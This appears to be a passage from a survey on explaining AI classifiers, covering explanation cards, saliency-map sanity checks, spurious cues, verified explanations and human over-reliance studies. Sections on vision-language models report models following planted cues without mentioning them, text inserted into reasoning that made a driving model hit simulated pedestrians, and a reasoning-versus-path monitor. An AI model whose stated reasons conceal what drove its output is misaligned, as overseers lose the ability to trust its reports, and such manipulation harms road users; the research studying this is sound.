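A reader who receives only an explanation can't check whether the model is simple enough to support the obvious interpretation, but the provider often can. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions are valid and which are not.

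One of their examples is for a loan applicant. The decision tree has refused the loan, and the counterfactual is that the applicant would get it with savings of 100 Deutschmarks. Most people would assume that savings of 200 would also be enough, that the advice will still hold if other things change, and that it applies to similar applicants. None of this follows from the counterfactual. The card addresses each assumption:

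- Any savings above 100 marks will do, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependents might.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative when it comes with a region in which it remains valid. The card also shows the size of the region. If an ordinary change in circumstances would fall outside it, the applicant can see that the advice is nearly useless.

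Their card for SHAP scores is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age. On a chart of many patients, older patients have higher scores for age, but the doctor can't conclude from this that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. For one patient in their data, the predicted risk fell with age, although the chart suggested it would rise. Changing a patient's age can also change the scores of the other features, and the chart for age doesn't include those changes.

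To reveal such cases, the card takes the 50 most similar patients and varies each one's age while keeping everything else fixed. It then shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the scores. The chart is a good guide to how the prediction changes with age if the lines are close together, but the doctor should not use it for this if they are far apart. The chart is exact for a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as in the boosted obstacle example.

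The obstacle tree needs only a short card. It could state that the woman's outline and pace have positive scores because they make the label "person" more likely on average, that they have no effect away from a crosswalk, and that every object away from a crosswalk is labelled "other". The last two statements come from her sufficient reason, so a provider can use a solver to write the card for models small enough to analyse exactly. For larger models, the provider has to test many altered instances, and the card should state that its claims hold only for the cases tested.

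## Explaining image classifiers and models that give reasons in words

Methods for explaining classifiers of tabular data work because each feature means something to the reader. A reader can understand "not near a crosswalk" but learns nothing from "pixel 20,417 has a brightness of 93". Even a small photograph, 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels. If a pedestrian takes one step, most of the pixels around her change, although the correct label stays the same. A network relies on patterns it learned in training, such as an arrangement of edges that often appears around knees. Nobody named these patterns, and many match nothing that people have a word for.

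### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map colours an image to show which parts affected the score for a category. One common kind uses gradients:

1. The program runs the network on the image and notes the score for, say, "pedestrian".
2. It works backwards through the layers to find each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. It colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient.

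If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out. In a deep network, the gradients differ from image to image and hold only for tiny changes. They can also mislead when confidence is high. If the network turns a total into a confidence p with the formula given earlier for boosted trees, each gradient contains the factor p × (1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only about 0.01 at 99%, which makes every pixel look less important. Developers can avoid this by using the gradient of the total instead.

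Maps of single pixels tend to look like noise. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses a set of coarse grids from one of the network's last layers, each recording where in the picture one learned pattern appears. It weights the grids by their gradients and adds them up, which produces a smooth blob over, for example, the lower half of a person. The blob would look much the same whether the network responded to the legs, the shoes or the crosswalk stripes behind them.

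### Hiding parts of the image

Masking tests larger changes. The program covers one region of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. Suppose a network labels an image "pedestrian" if the score is at least 0.5:

| Region hidden | Score for "pedestrian" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | |
| Legs | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Background | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Hiding the legs changes the label, so the label depended on that region, at least with this kind of cover. To test whether the legs alone are enough for the label, the program would have to hide everything else. The drops are not shares of the score, since they add up to 0.49 rather than 0.82.

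The small drop for the background does not prove that the network ignores it. For a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the obstacle tree requires either an upright outline or a walking pace. Removing one leaves the label unchanged because the other is still there, so the label changes only when both are removed. The background could likewise matter when a parked car hides the legs. If hiding both regions lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.10, that would show that the background affects the score.

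The cover can also cause part of the drop. A grey rectangle where the legs should be is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to that strangeness. Image-editing programs can now remove an object and fill in what was probably behind it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared three such programs on driving scenes. Five people rated the quality of the best one's edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of square patches, so researchers can leave a patch out of the input instead of covering it.

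### Prototypes and named concepts

A prototype network stores parts of its training images. To classify a new image, it finds the region most similar to each stored part, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. If a region has a similarity of 0.9 to a pedestrian's legs in a training image, and that part has a weight of 2, the match adds 1.8 to the score for "pedestrian". The user can see both pictures and the numbers. But the network measures similarity using patterns it learned, so the user can't tell from the two pictures whether they matched because of the shape of the legs or the grey of the road behind them.

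Concept methods name some of these patterns. A network represents each image as a long list of numbers, and many human concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) find these directions with CLIP, a model that places pictures and their captions close together in a shared space. For example, they write several captions that mention "harbour" and average CLIP's representations of them. They then use a linear map, fitted on training images, to translate between CLIP's space and the classifier's.

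The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's representation and the concept's direction. The program erases a concept by changing the representation so that this strength becomes zero and the strengths of other concepts change as little as possible. It then checks whether the label changes. Older concept methods measured how sensitive a score was to a concept, or erased one concept at a time. Canizales and colleagues erase sets of concepts, so they can look for sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations made of words instead of pixels.

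With 20 concepts, there are over a million combinations to erase. The program can check a reason by testing only one of them if restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to a different one. Canizales and colleagues present evidence that this assumption usually holds. The explanations also depend on the list of concepts and on how cleanly the program can erase them.

Among the results for correctly labelled images, "harbour" alone was sufficient for "ship" and "forest" alone was sufficient for "deer". The classifier seems to have recognised the surroundings instead of the object. However, pictures of harbours usually contain ships, so the direction for "harbour" may partly represent ships. An engineer should test this with pictures of empty harbours.

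### Tests of heat maps

Heat maps often look convincing because they highlight the object a person would look at. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced its learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't help find faults in what the network learned.

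Some maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods that failed this test, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, which produces crisp pictures of edges. These pictures can look like explanations even when the weights are random.

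The failures depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a fairer test using pictures that each contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network classifies the shape and another classifies the digit. A useful map should highlight a different object for each network, and guided backpropagation passed this test. The method can therefore locate the right object in some tasks, but users can't assume it will in a new one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomisation tests to detectors, which locate objects as well as labelling them. Developers can run the same tests on their own network before relying on its maps.

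### Incidental cues

Heat maps have revealed some serious faults in classifiers. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures in its training data. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation, and they call a classifier that uses one a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

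Ordinary testing often misses a classifier's reliance on these cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data usually contain the same cue as the training data, so average accuracy stays high. The errors appear in the few images without the cue, such as those of pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

A heat map also can't highlight a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows this with an artificial red patch. A network trained on data in which the patch was a cue for "sheep" often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the patch was absent from the misclassified picture. The researchers then looked for the training images that had most influenced the label, and for the pixels that mattered in those images.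 The most influential image was of a sheep with the patch, and the patch stood out. The same problem arises with the woman with the bicycle, because a photograph of her would contain no crosswalk to highlight.

Other recent methods search a whole dataset for cues. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches that matter lie inside or outside the object. Two networks with the same design could differ substantially in how much they relied on incidental cues because of how they were trained. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations for one category and has people review them. This exposed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause.

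*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, focuses on examples where a cue conflicts with the correct label. The same idea would work for images. Suppose an engineer suspects that a network uses crosswalk stripes to recognise people. She collects 200 pictures of crosswalks without people and 1,000 of other roads without people. If the network wrongly outputs "person" for 30 of the crosswalk pictures (15%) and 20 of the others (2%), it probably relies on the stripes. She can then add or remove stripes in individual pictures to confirm this. The test needs no heat map, but she has to suspect the cue first.

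### Exact reasons for networks

Programs can now find sufficient reasons for some image networks, with a narrower guarantee than the one for trees. For an image x, a set of pixels S is sufficient within a distance ε if every image z that meets these conditions gets the same label:

- zᵢ = xᵢ for every pixel i in S
- |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the other pixels may change by only 1% of the range, so the guarantee does not cover replacing the background with a different street.

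As with trees, the program frees pixels and checks whether any permitted image changes the label. This check is slow for a large network, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut. It encloses the network's scores between simpler linear functions and calculates how much each pixel could help another category win, at worst. If the sum for a group of pixels is too small to change the label, the program can free them all at once. Testing each pixel separately isn't enough, because two pixels that are harmless alone may change the label together.

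On a network for traffic signs, this took an average of 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels in the reason, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for an earlier method. The linear functions overestimate the effect a group of pixels can have, so some of the 322 could in principle be unnecessary. Adding an exact check brought the total to 138 seconds and did not shorten these reasons on average, but it did shorten the reasons for a network that reads handwritten digits. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a widely used kind of deep network, on small colour photographs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) takes a related approach, starting with a simplified network and refining it until the explanation is small enough.

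Larger networks and larger values of ε take far longer. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested a digit classifier with about 230,000 non-linear units, letting brightness change by up to a quarter of its range. A standard reason took about four hours per image and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The program included all of them only because it ran out of time before it could decide. Reasons for colour photographs took over seven hours on average.

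De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those that can vary without changing the label, those for which the program found a label change, and those it could not decide. For the digits, this took 74 minutes and found 207 pixels in the second group and 249 in the third. Their example is much easier to read than a standard reason, since the pixels in the second group show how one digit could turn into another. But a list of hundreds of pixels still doesn't name what the network recognised. People currently have to choose between a guarantee about pixels and a more readable explanation, such as one made of concepts, whose guarantee depends on more assumptions.

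### Explaining a sequence of labels

A vehicle classifies the same object many times, because a detector finds and labels objects in each frame. A tracker then matches these objects to those in the previous frame, and another program predicts where each object will go from its label and past positions. The system at Tempe changed its label for the woman several times before the crash, so explaining any one of those labels would not explain the vehicle's behaviour.

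To explain a change of label, an engineer can compare the frames on either side of it. Suppose the obstacle tree receives these values for someone who emerges from behind a parked van and walks away from a crosswalk:

| Frame | C (crosswalk) | U (outline) | W (pace) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | person |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | other |

Between the frames, the crosswalk feature (C) changed and her outline came into view (U). The crosswalk explains the new label, because changing C alone would have switched it from "person" to "other", while changing U alone would have left it as "person".

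The cause may also lie outside the classifier. If the tracker mistakes her for a new object in frame 2, it loses her past positions. If the vehicle processes ten frames per second and brakes only after three consecutive "person" labels, a single wrong label can restart the count and delay braking by a few tenths of a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. An explanation of the sequence has to include these rules, as well as the labels and when they changed.

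Summaries of a sequence also need care, because an average over time can mostly describe a car waiting. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *VLADriveBench* that, at ten results per second, ten seconds at a red light produce 100 results, while two seconds of driving produce only 20. They average over each metre of road instead, which suits a study of driving but would hide a label that flickered while the car stood still.

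### Models that state their reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it can label an obstacle and give a reason in ordinary words. Many such models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A vision-language-action model also produces an action, such as a path for a car. It might write "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then output a path along which the car stops.

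Explanations in words are the easiest to read, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The answer may depend on something that the text omits. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some driving models generate both the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. Nobody can directly observe whether a stated reason determined the answer. *SIFT* (2026) explains that researchers have to approximate this, for example by planting a cue that they know will decide the answer.

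In a planted-cue test, researchers add a cue that favours a wrong answer, then check whether the model chooses that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in images but mentioned explicit cues in text more often.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, measured both effects on the same pictures. One task was to name the colour of a polygon. They took 50 scenes that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly and added a mark endorsing a wrong colour, then repeated the test with a misleading written hint as well:

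| Cue | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Mark and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With both cues, the model's reasoning was more open but its answers were worse. The reasoning left out the mark in 41 of the 49 wrong answers, including 35 where it mentioned only the written hint. The experiment can't show whether the model failed to recognise the mark as a cue or recognised it but left it out. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the mark much less often, choosing the endorsed answer in 8 of 48 scenes, but this rose to 24 with the written hint.

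Asking the model to be more open did not reliably help. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the hinted answer 39 times. On photographs with altered colours, silent errors rose from 83% to 95%. A model that acknowledges a misleading hint may therefore still have followed it.

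### Editing the stated reasons

Researchers can also change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this test to models that fill in an intermediate structure before deciding. Suppose a model writes "crosswalk: no, outline: yes, pace: yes" and then answers "other", which matches the list under the obstacle tree's rule. The researcher changes the first entry to "crosswalk: yes". If the model still answers "other", the list did not determine the answer. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and influences the output when researchers insert different reasoning.

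Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving models. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". A network can react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. These are the average shifts in the planned path, in metres:

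| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but even its largest response was only 19.46% of its response to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of two metres, more than half the width of many traffic lanes.

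They also removed objects given as reasons in the models' text. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match that reasoning. Even without edits, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of the 155 scenes where its text specified left or right, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. The measure is crude, since a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right may count as a contradiction. Still, Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of only one centimetre apart, so its text was almost useless for predicting the side.

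### When agreement is misleading

AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer example in ORION. The speed changes in its text matched its driving in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. They then inserted a passage that ORION had written before braking into a scene with an empty road, and it shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so in 81.4% of steps. The word "depicts", repeated, did so in 90.4% and had nearly twice the effect. The text and the driving agreed because both responded to the same scene, not because the meaning of the text controlled the driving.

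Alpamayo-1.5 had less agreement but did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. When real obstacles were present, they inserted text saying that the road was clear and the vehicle should accelerate. The vehicle, which always stopped for pedestrians without this text, then hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. It stopped for a car blocking the lane regardless of the text.

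Both studies rank Alpamayo-1.5 above ORION for responding to the text's meaning, but they disagree about how strongly it responds. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence, so they treat their figures as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real footage, so their figures are a better guide to ordinary driving. The crashes also show that when a model follows its reasoning faithfully, a mistake in the text can cause a driving error.

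Answering questions well is even weaker evidence. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects affected a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1). This correlation doesn't test whether a given model acts on its own reasons. When Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning, its path stayed the same, but they used only one scene, so this is weak evidence compared with the larger experiments.

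Developers can train driving models to make the scene, the stated reasons and the chosen path more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples and found that further training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to detect contradictions between the scene, the reasons and the path, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. The driving model was 4% more consistent than one rewarded only for agreement between reasoning and action, and it responded 1.6 times as well to rare altered scenes. They acknowledge that a model can produce perfectly consistent text while computing the action some other way.

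The same limit applies to checks while the vehicle is moving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares each stated reason with the planned path. It could catch a path that goes right when the text reads "left". It would pass most of ORION's explanations because they agree with the driving, so developers also need to edit the reasoning in tests before anyone relies on it.

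## Testing whether explanations help operators catch errors

An explanation can match a classifier's computation exactly and still not help an operator decide whether to accept or override a label. It can even make a wrong label more convincing. The habit of accepting wrong output, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias, matters wherever a law or safety plan relies on human oversight to catch a system's mistakes. Finding out how an explanation affects operators' decisions requires testing it on people.

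### Comparing three groups

The basic experiment divides people at random into three groups, who all judge the same cases:

- One group sees only the case.
- Another sees the case and the classifier's label.
- The last sees the case, the label and the explanation.

The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between people who see only the label and people who see the label with an explanation. If a study instead compares people who see both with people who have no help, the measured effect of the explanation also includes the effect of the label.

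The test must include some cases that the classifier gets wrong, and researchers should report the results for those cases separately. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians only on chest X-rays for which the AI output was correct. Its results therefore cannot show how physicians respond to AI errors, as the paper acknowledges.

Average accuracy can hide a drop in the number of errors operators catch, as an invented example shows. A classifier labels 100 objects and gets 90 right. Operators can accept or override each label, and an override always changes a right label to a wrong one, or the reverse. Without explanations, operators accept 95% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 99% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones.

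| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, of 90 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Wrong labels overridden, of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct outcomes, of 100 | 87.5 | 90.1 |

With explanations, accuracy rises by 2.6 points only because the operators override fewer right labels, and they catch half as many errors. Suppose accepting a wrong label does k times as much harm as overriding a right one. The total harm is then 4.5 + 8k without explanations and 0.9 + 9k with them, so the explanations do more harm than good if k is above 3.6. If a wrong label can kill a pedestrian and a needless override only makes the vehicle brake, k is far higher than that.

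With so few errors, the two groups differ by only one caught error per operator, which is hard to detect in a small study. Researchers can add more errors, but operators who notice them may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues addressed this problem. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

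### The most an explanation could achieve

An experiment may find no benefit because the explanation is bad, because people use it badly, or because there was nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, distinguish these possibilities by calculating what an ideal user would achieve. This user knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If R is the ideal user's average score with the information in brackets, there are three quantities to compare:

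- theoretical value = R(everything known about the case) − R(nothing about the case)
- complementary value = R(everything known about the case) − R(what people decided without the explanation)
- behavioural value = real people's score with the explanation − their score without it

In the invented example, an ideal user who knows nothing about the individual objects accepts every label and gets 90 right. Suppose the camera images contain enough information to identify six of the ten errors without false alarms. The ideal user can then get 96 right, so the theoretical value is 6.

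For the complementary value, the ideal user sees only the operators' decisions. Without explanations, the operators overrode 4.5 right labels and 2 wrong ones. Most of these overrides were mistakes, so the ideal user ignores them and still gets 90. The complementary value is also 6, so an explanation could help a lot.

The operators with explanations get 90.1 right, only 0.1 more than if they had accepted every label, even though the behavioural value is 2.6 out of 6. These figures give every mistake the same weight. Guo and colleagues let the researcher choose the scoring, and for a safety-critical system it should reflect how much harm each mistake does.

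An explanation calculated from a case's features and its label can be proved worthless to an ideal user who already has both, because it contains nothing new. It can help real people only because they don't make full use of the information they have. The proof does not cover operators who can't see some of the classifier's inputs, such as the lidar measurements, because they may learn something new from the explanation.

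Developers can estimate the first two values before they show anyone an explanation. Guo and colleagues show the benefit of doing so by reanalysing two early experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8, but heat maps of random words raised it by 7. Much of the improvement probably did not come from what the heat maps revealed about the classifier.

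The other experiment, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The reanalysis found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked, so the calculation would have predicted how little the explanations helped.

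Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar problem with readable models in the same year. They asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Clinicians with good and bad advice

The best-known test with deliberately bad advice is a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked them to find the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a biased one. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps. Working alone, they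 were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps had exposed an incidental cue, as engineers hope they will, but the clinicians still had to realise what a highlighted bone implied about the prediction.

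With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps might therefore undo more than half of the harm from biased advice or add slightly to it, so they can't be counted on as a safeguard.

Explanations in words did better in a recent experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each of them 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received either a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns give the share of answers that matched the AI's first choice. Where there is a range, it covers cases with correct and incorrect explanations:

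| Support | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed AI when it was right | Followed AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. It helped more than the list of five, which seems to have discouraged them from considering anything else, but the last column shows no improvement over the diagnosis alone.

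Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format. The reasoning still showed a benefit in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The experiment is good evidence that the format matters, but weak evidence that explanations in words help experts catch errors.

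The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a smaller study that came close to the basic design. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

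### Combining the studies

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that people perform better with an AI that explains its outputs than they do alone, but that the explanations themselves add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. Compared with no support, an AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70% of those working alone. Compared with the same AI without explanations, the improvement was only 0.09, enough to move an average person past about 54% of those using the AI without explanations. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this second improvement was 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. Feature scores, examples and counterfactuals did not differ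 significantly from one another.

Haag measured only accuracy, so the results could hide the trade-off in the invented example, where operators accept more correct labels but miss more errors.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) ask whether most experiments test explanations fairly. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review that found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which of their answers were correct.

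Only ten of the studies gave people this feedback in any condition. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range includes zero. A benefit from feedback is plausible, because people can't learn which explanations signal a bad prediction unless they find out which predictions were bad. But no study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may account for the result.

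### Pilots and controllers

Vehicle operators have less time than most people in these experiments. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet that helped them choose where to land in an emergency. The tablet ranked airports rather than classifying them, but the pilots also had to decide when to disregard its advice.

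In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover. The recommendation had a hidden flaw: other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up, and the system did not consider traffic. Eight pilots used each version of the tablet:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings, available throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
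| Recommendations with coloured warnings | 6 of 8 |
| Recommendations, with warnings throughout the flight | 3 of 8 |

The coloured warnings showed which criteria an airport failed or barely met, so they partly explained the recommendations. They could not show a criterion the system lacked, such as traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, but most of the pilots who received recommendations still overlooked traffic. The warnings also misled some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, and one pilot who considered them harmless said the colour had still drawn attention towards Hanover.

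Only the difference between 1 and 6 was statistically significant, and the study had no group with recommendations but no warnings, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Hurry was not the cause, because this was the only scenario without time pressure. After an engine failure, all three AI versions sped up decisions by an average of 85 to 119 seconds. When a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone did not clearly save time, because pilots had to check them first.

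Studies of people supervising simulated uninhabited vehicles have been more encouraging. According to the summary in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, showing the reasons for advice usually helps operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, although some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing the reasons helped but showing the system's confidence did not. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that extra information improved decisions only when it accompanied a recommendation.

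These explanations may have done better because the operators could check them. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues watched controllers evaluate two programs that direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each instruction. The controllers noticed that one program was responding to a plane that was catching up with another at only 12 knots. They considered this irrelevant, so they could diagnose the program as too cautious. Controllers know what a closing speed of 12 knots means, whereas few clinicians know what they can infer about a neural network from a highlighted bone. However, the sessions had no comparison group, so they don't show that controllers would have missed the mistake without the display.

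Guo and colleagues disagree with researchers who argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the advice. A statement that a model is often unreliable doesn't help an operator verify the advice in the present case, but it could still prompt her to rely more on what she can see for herself.

Asking operators for their opinions is a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 expert and student controllers on a program that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. Heat maps of the alternative routes reduced mental workload, according to measurements of brain activity, and made the controllers more willing to use the program. Neither result shows that they would notice a bad suggestion. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*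 reports a personnel-selection experiment with 320 working students, in which explanations increased participants' confidence in their decisions but did not protect them from wrong advice.

### Remedies and what they cost

Operators who commit to an answer before they see the classifier's label can't simply copy it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that asking for their judgement first can reduce over-reliance. However, it takes more time and loses some of the benefit of good advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested several ways of delaying advice, and none significantly improved overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those who didn't ask for it did better on the cases the AI got wrong and worse on the cases it got right. People who did ask were more likely to follow the advice, including when it was wrong, presumably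 because they were already unsure.

The results with the pilots' tablet suggest a less demanding approach, which is to help operators prepare before they have to decide. Pilots who had watched the airports throughout the flight often had a plan when the passenger fell ill, and could use the recommendation to confirm it. They decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Preparation helped less when the emergency was not one they had planned for.

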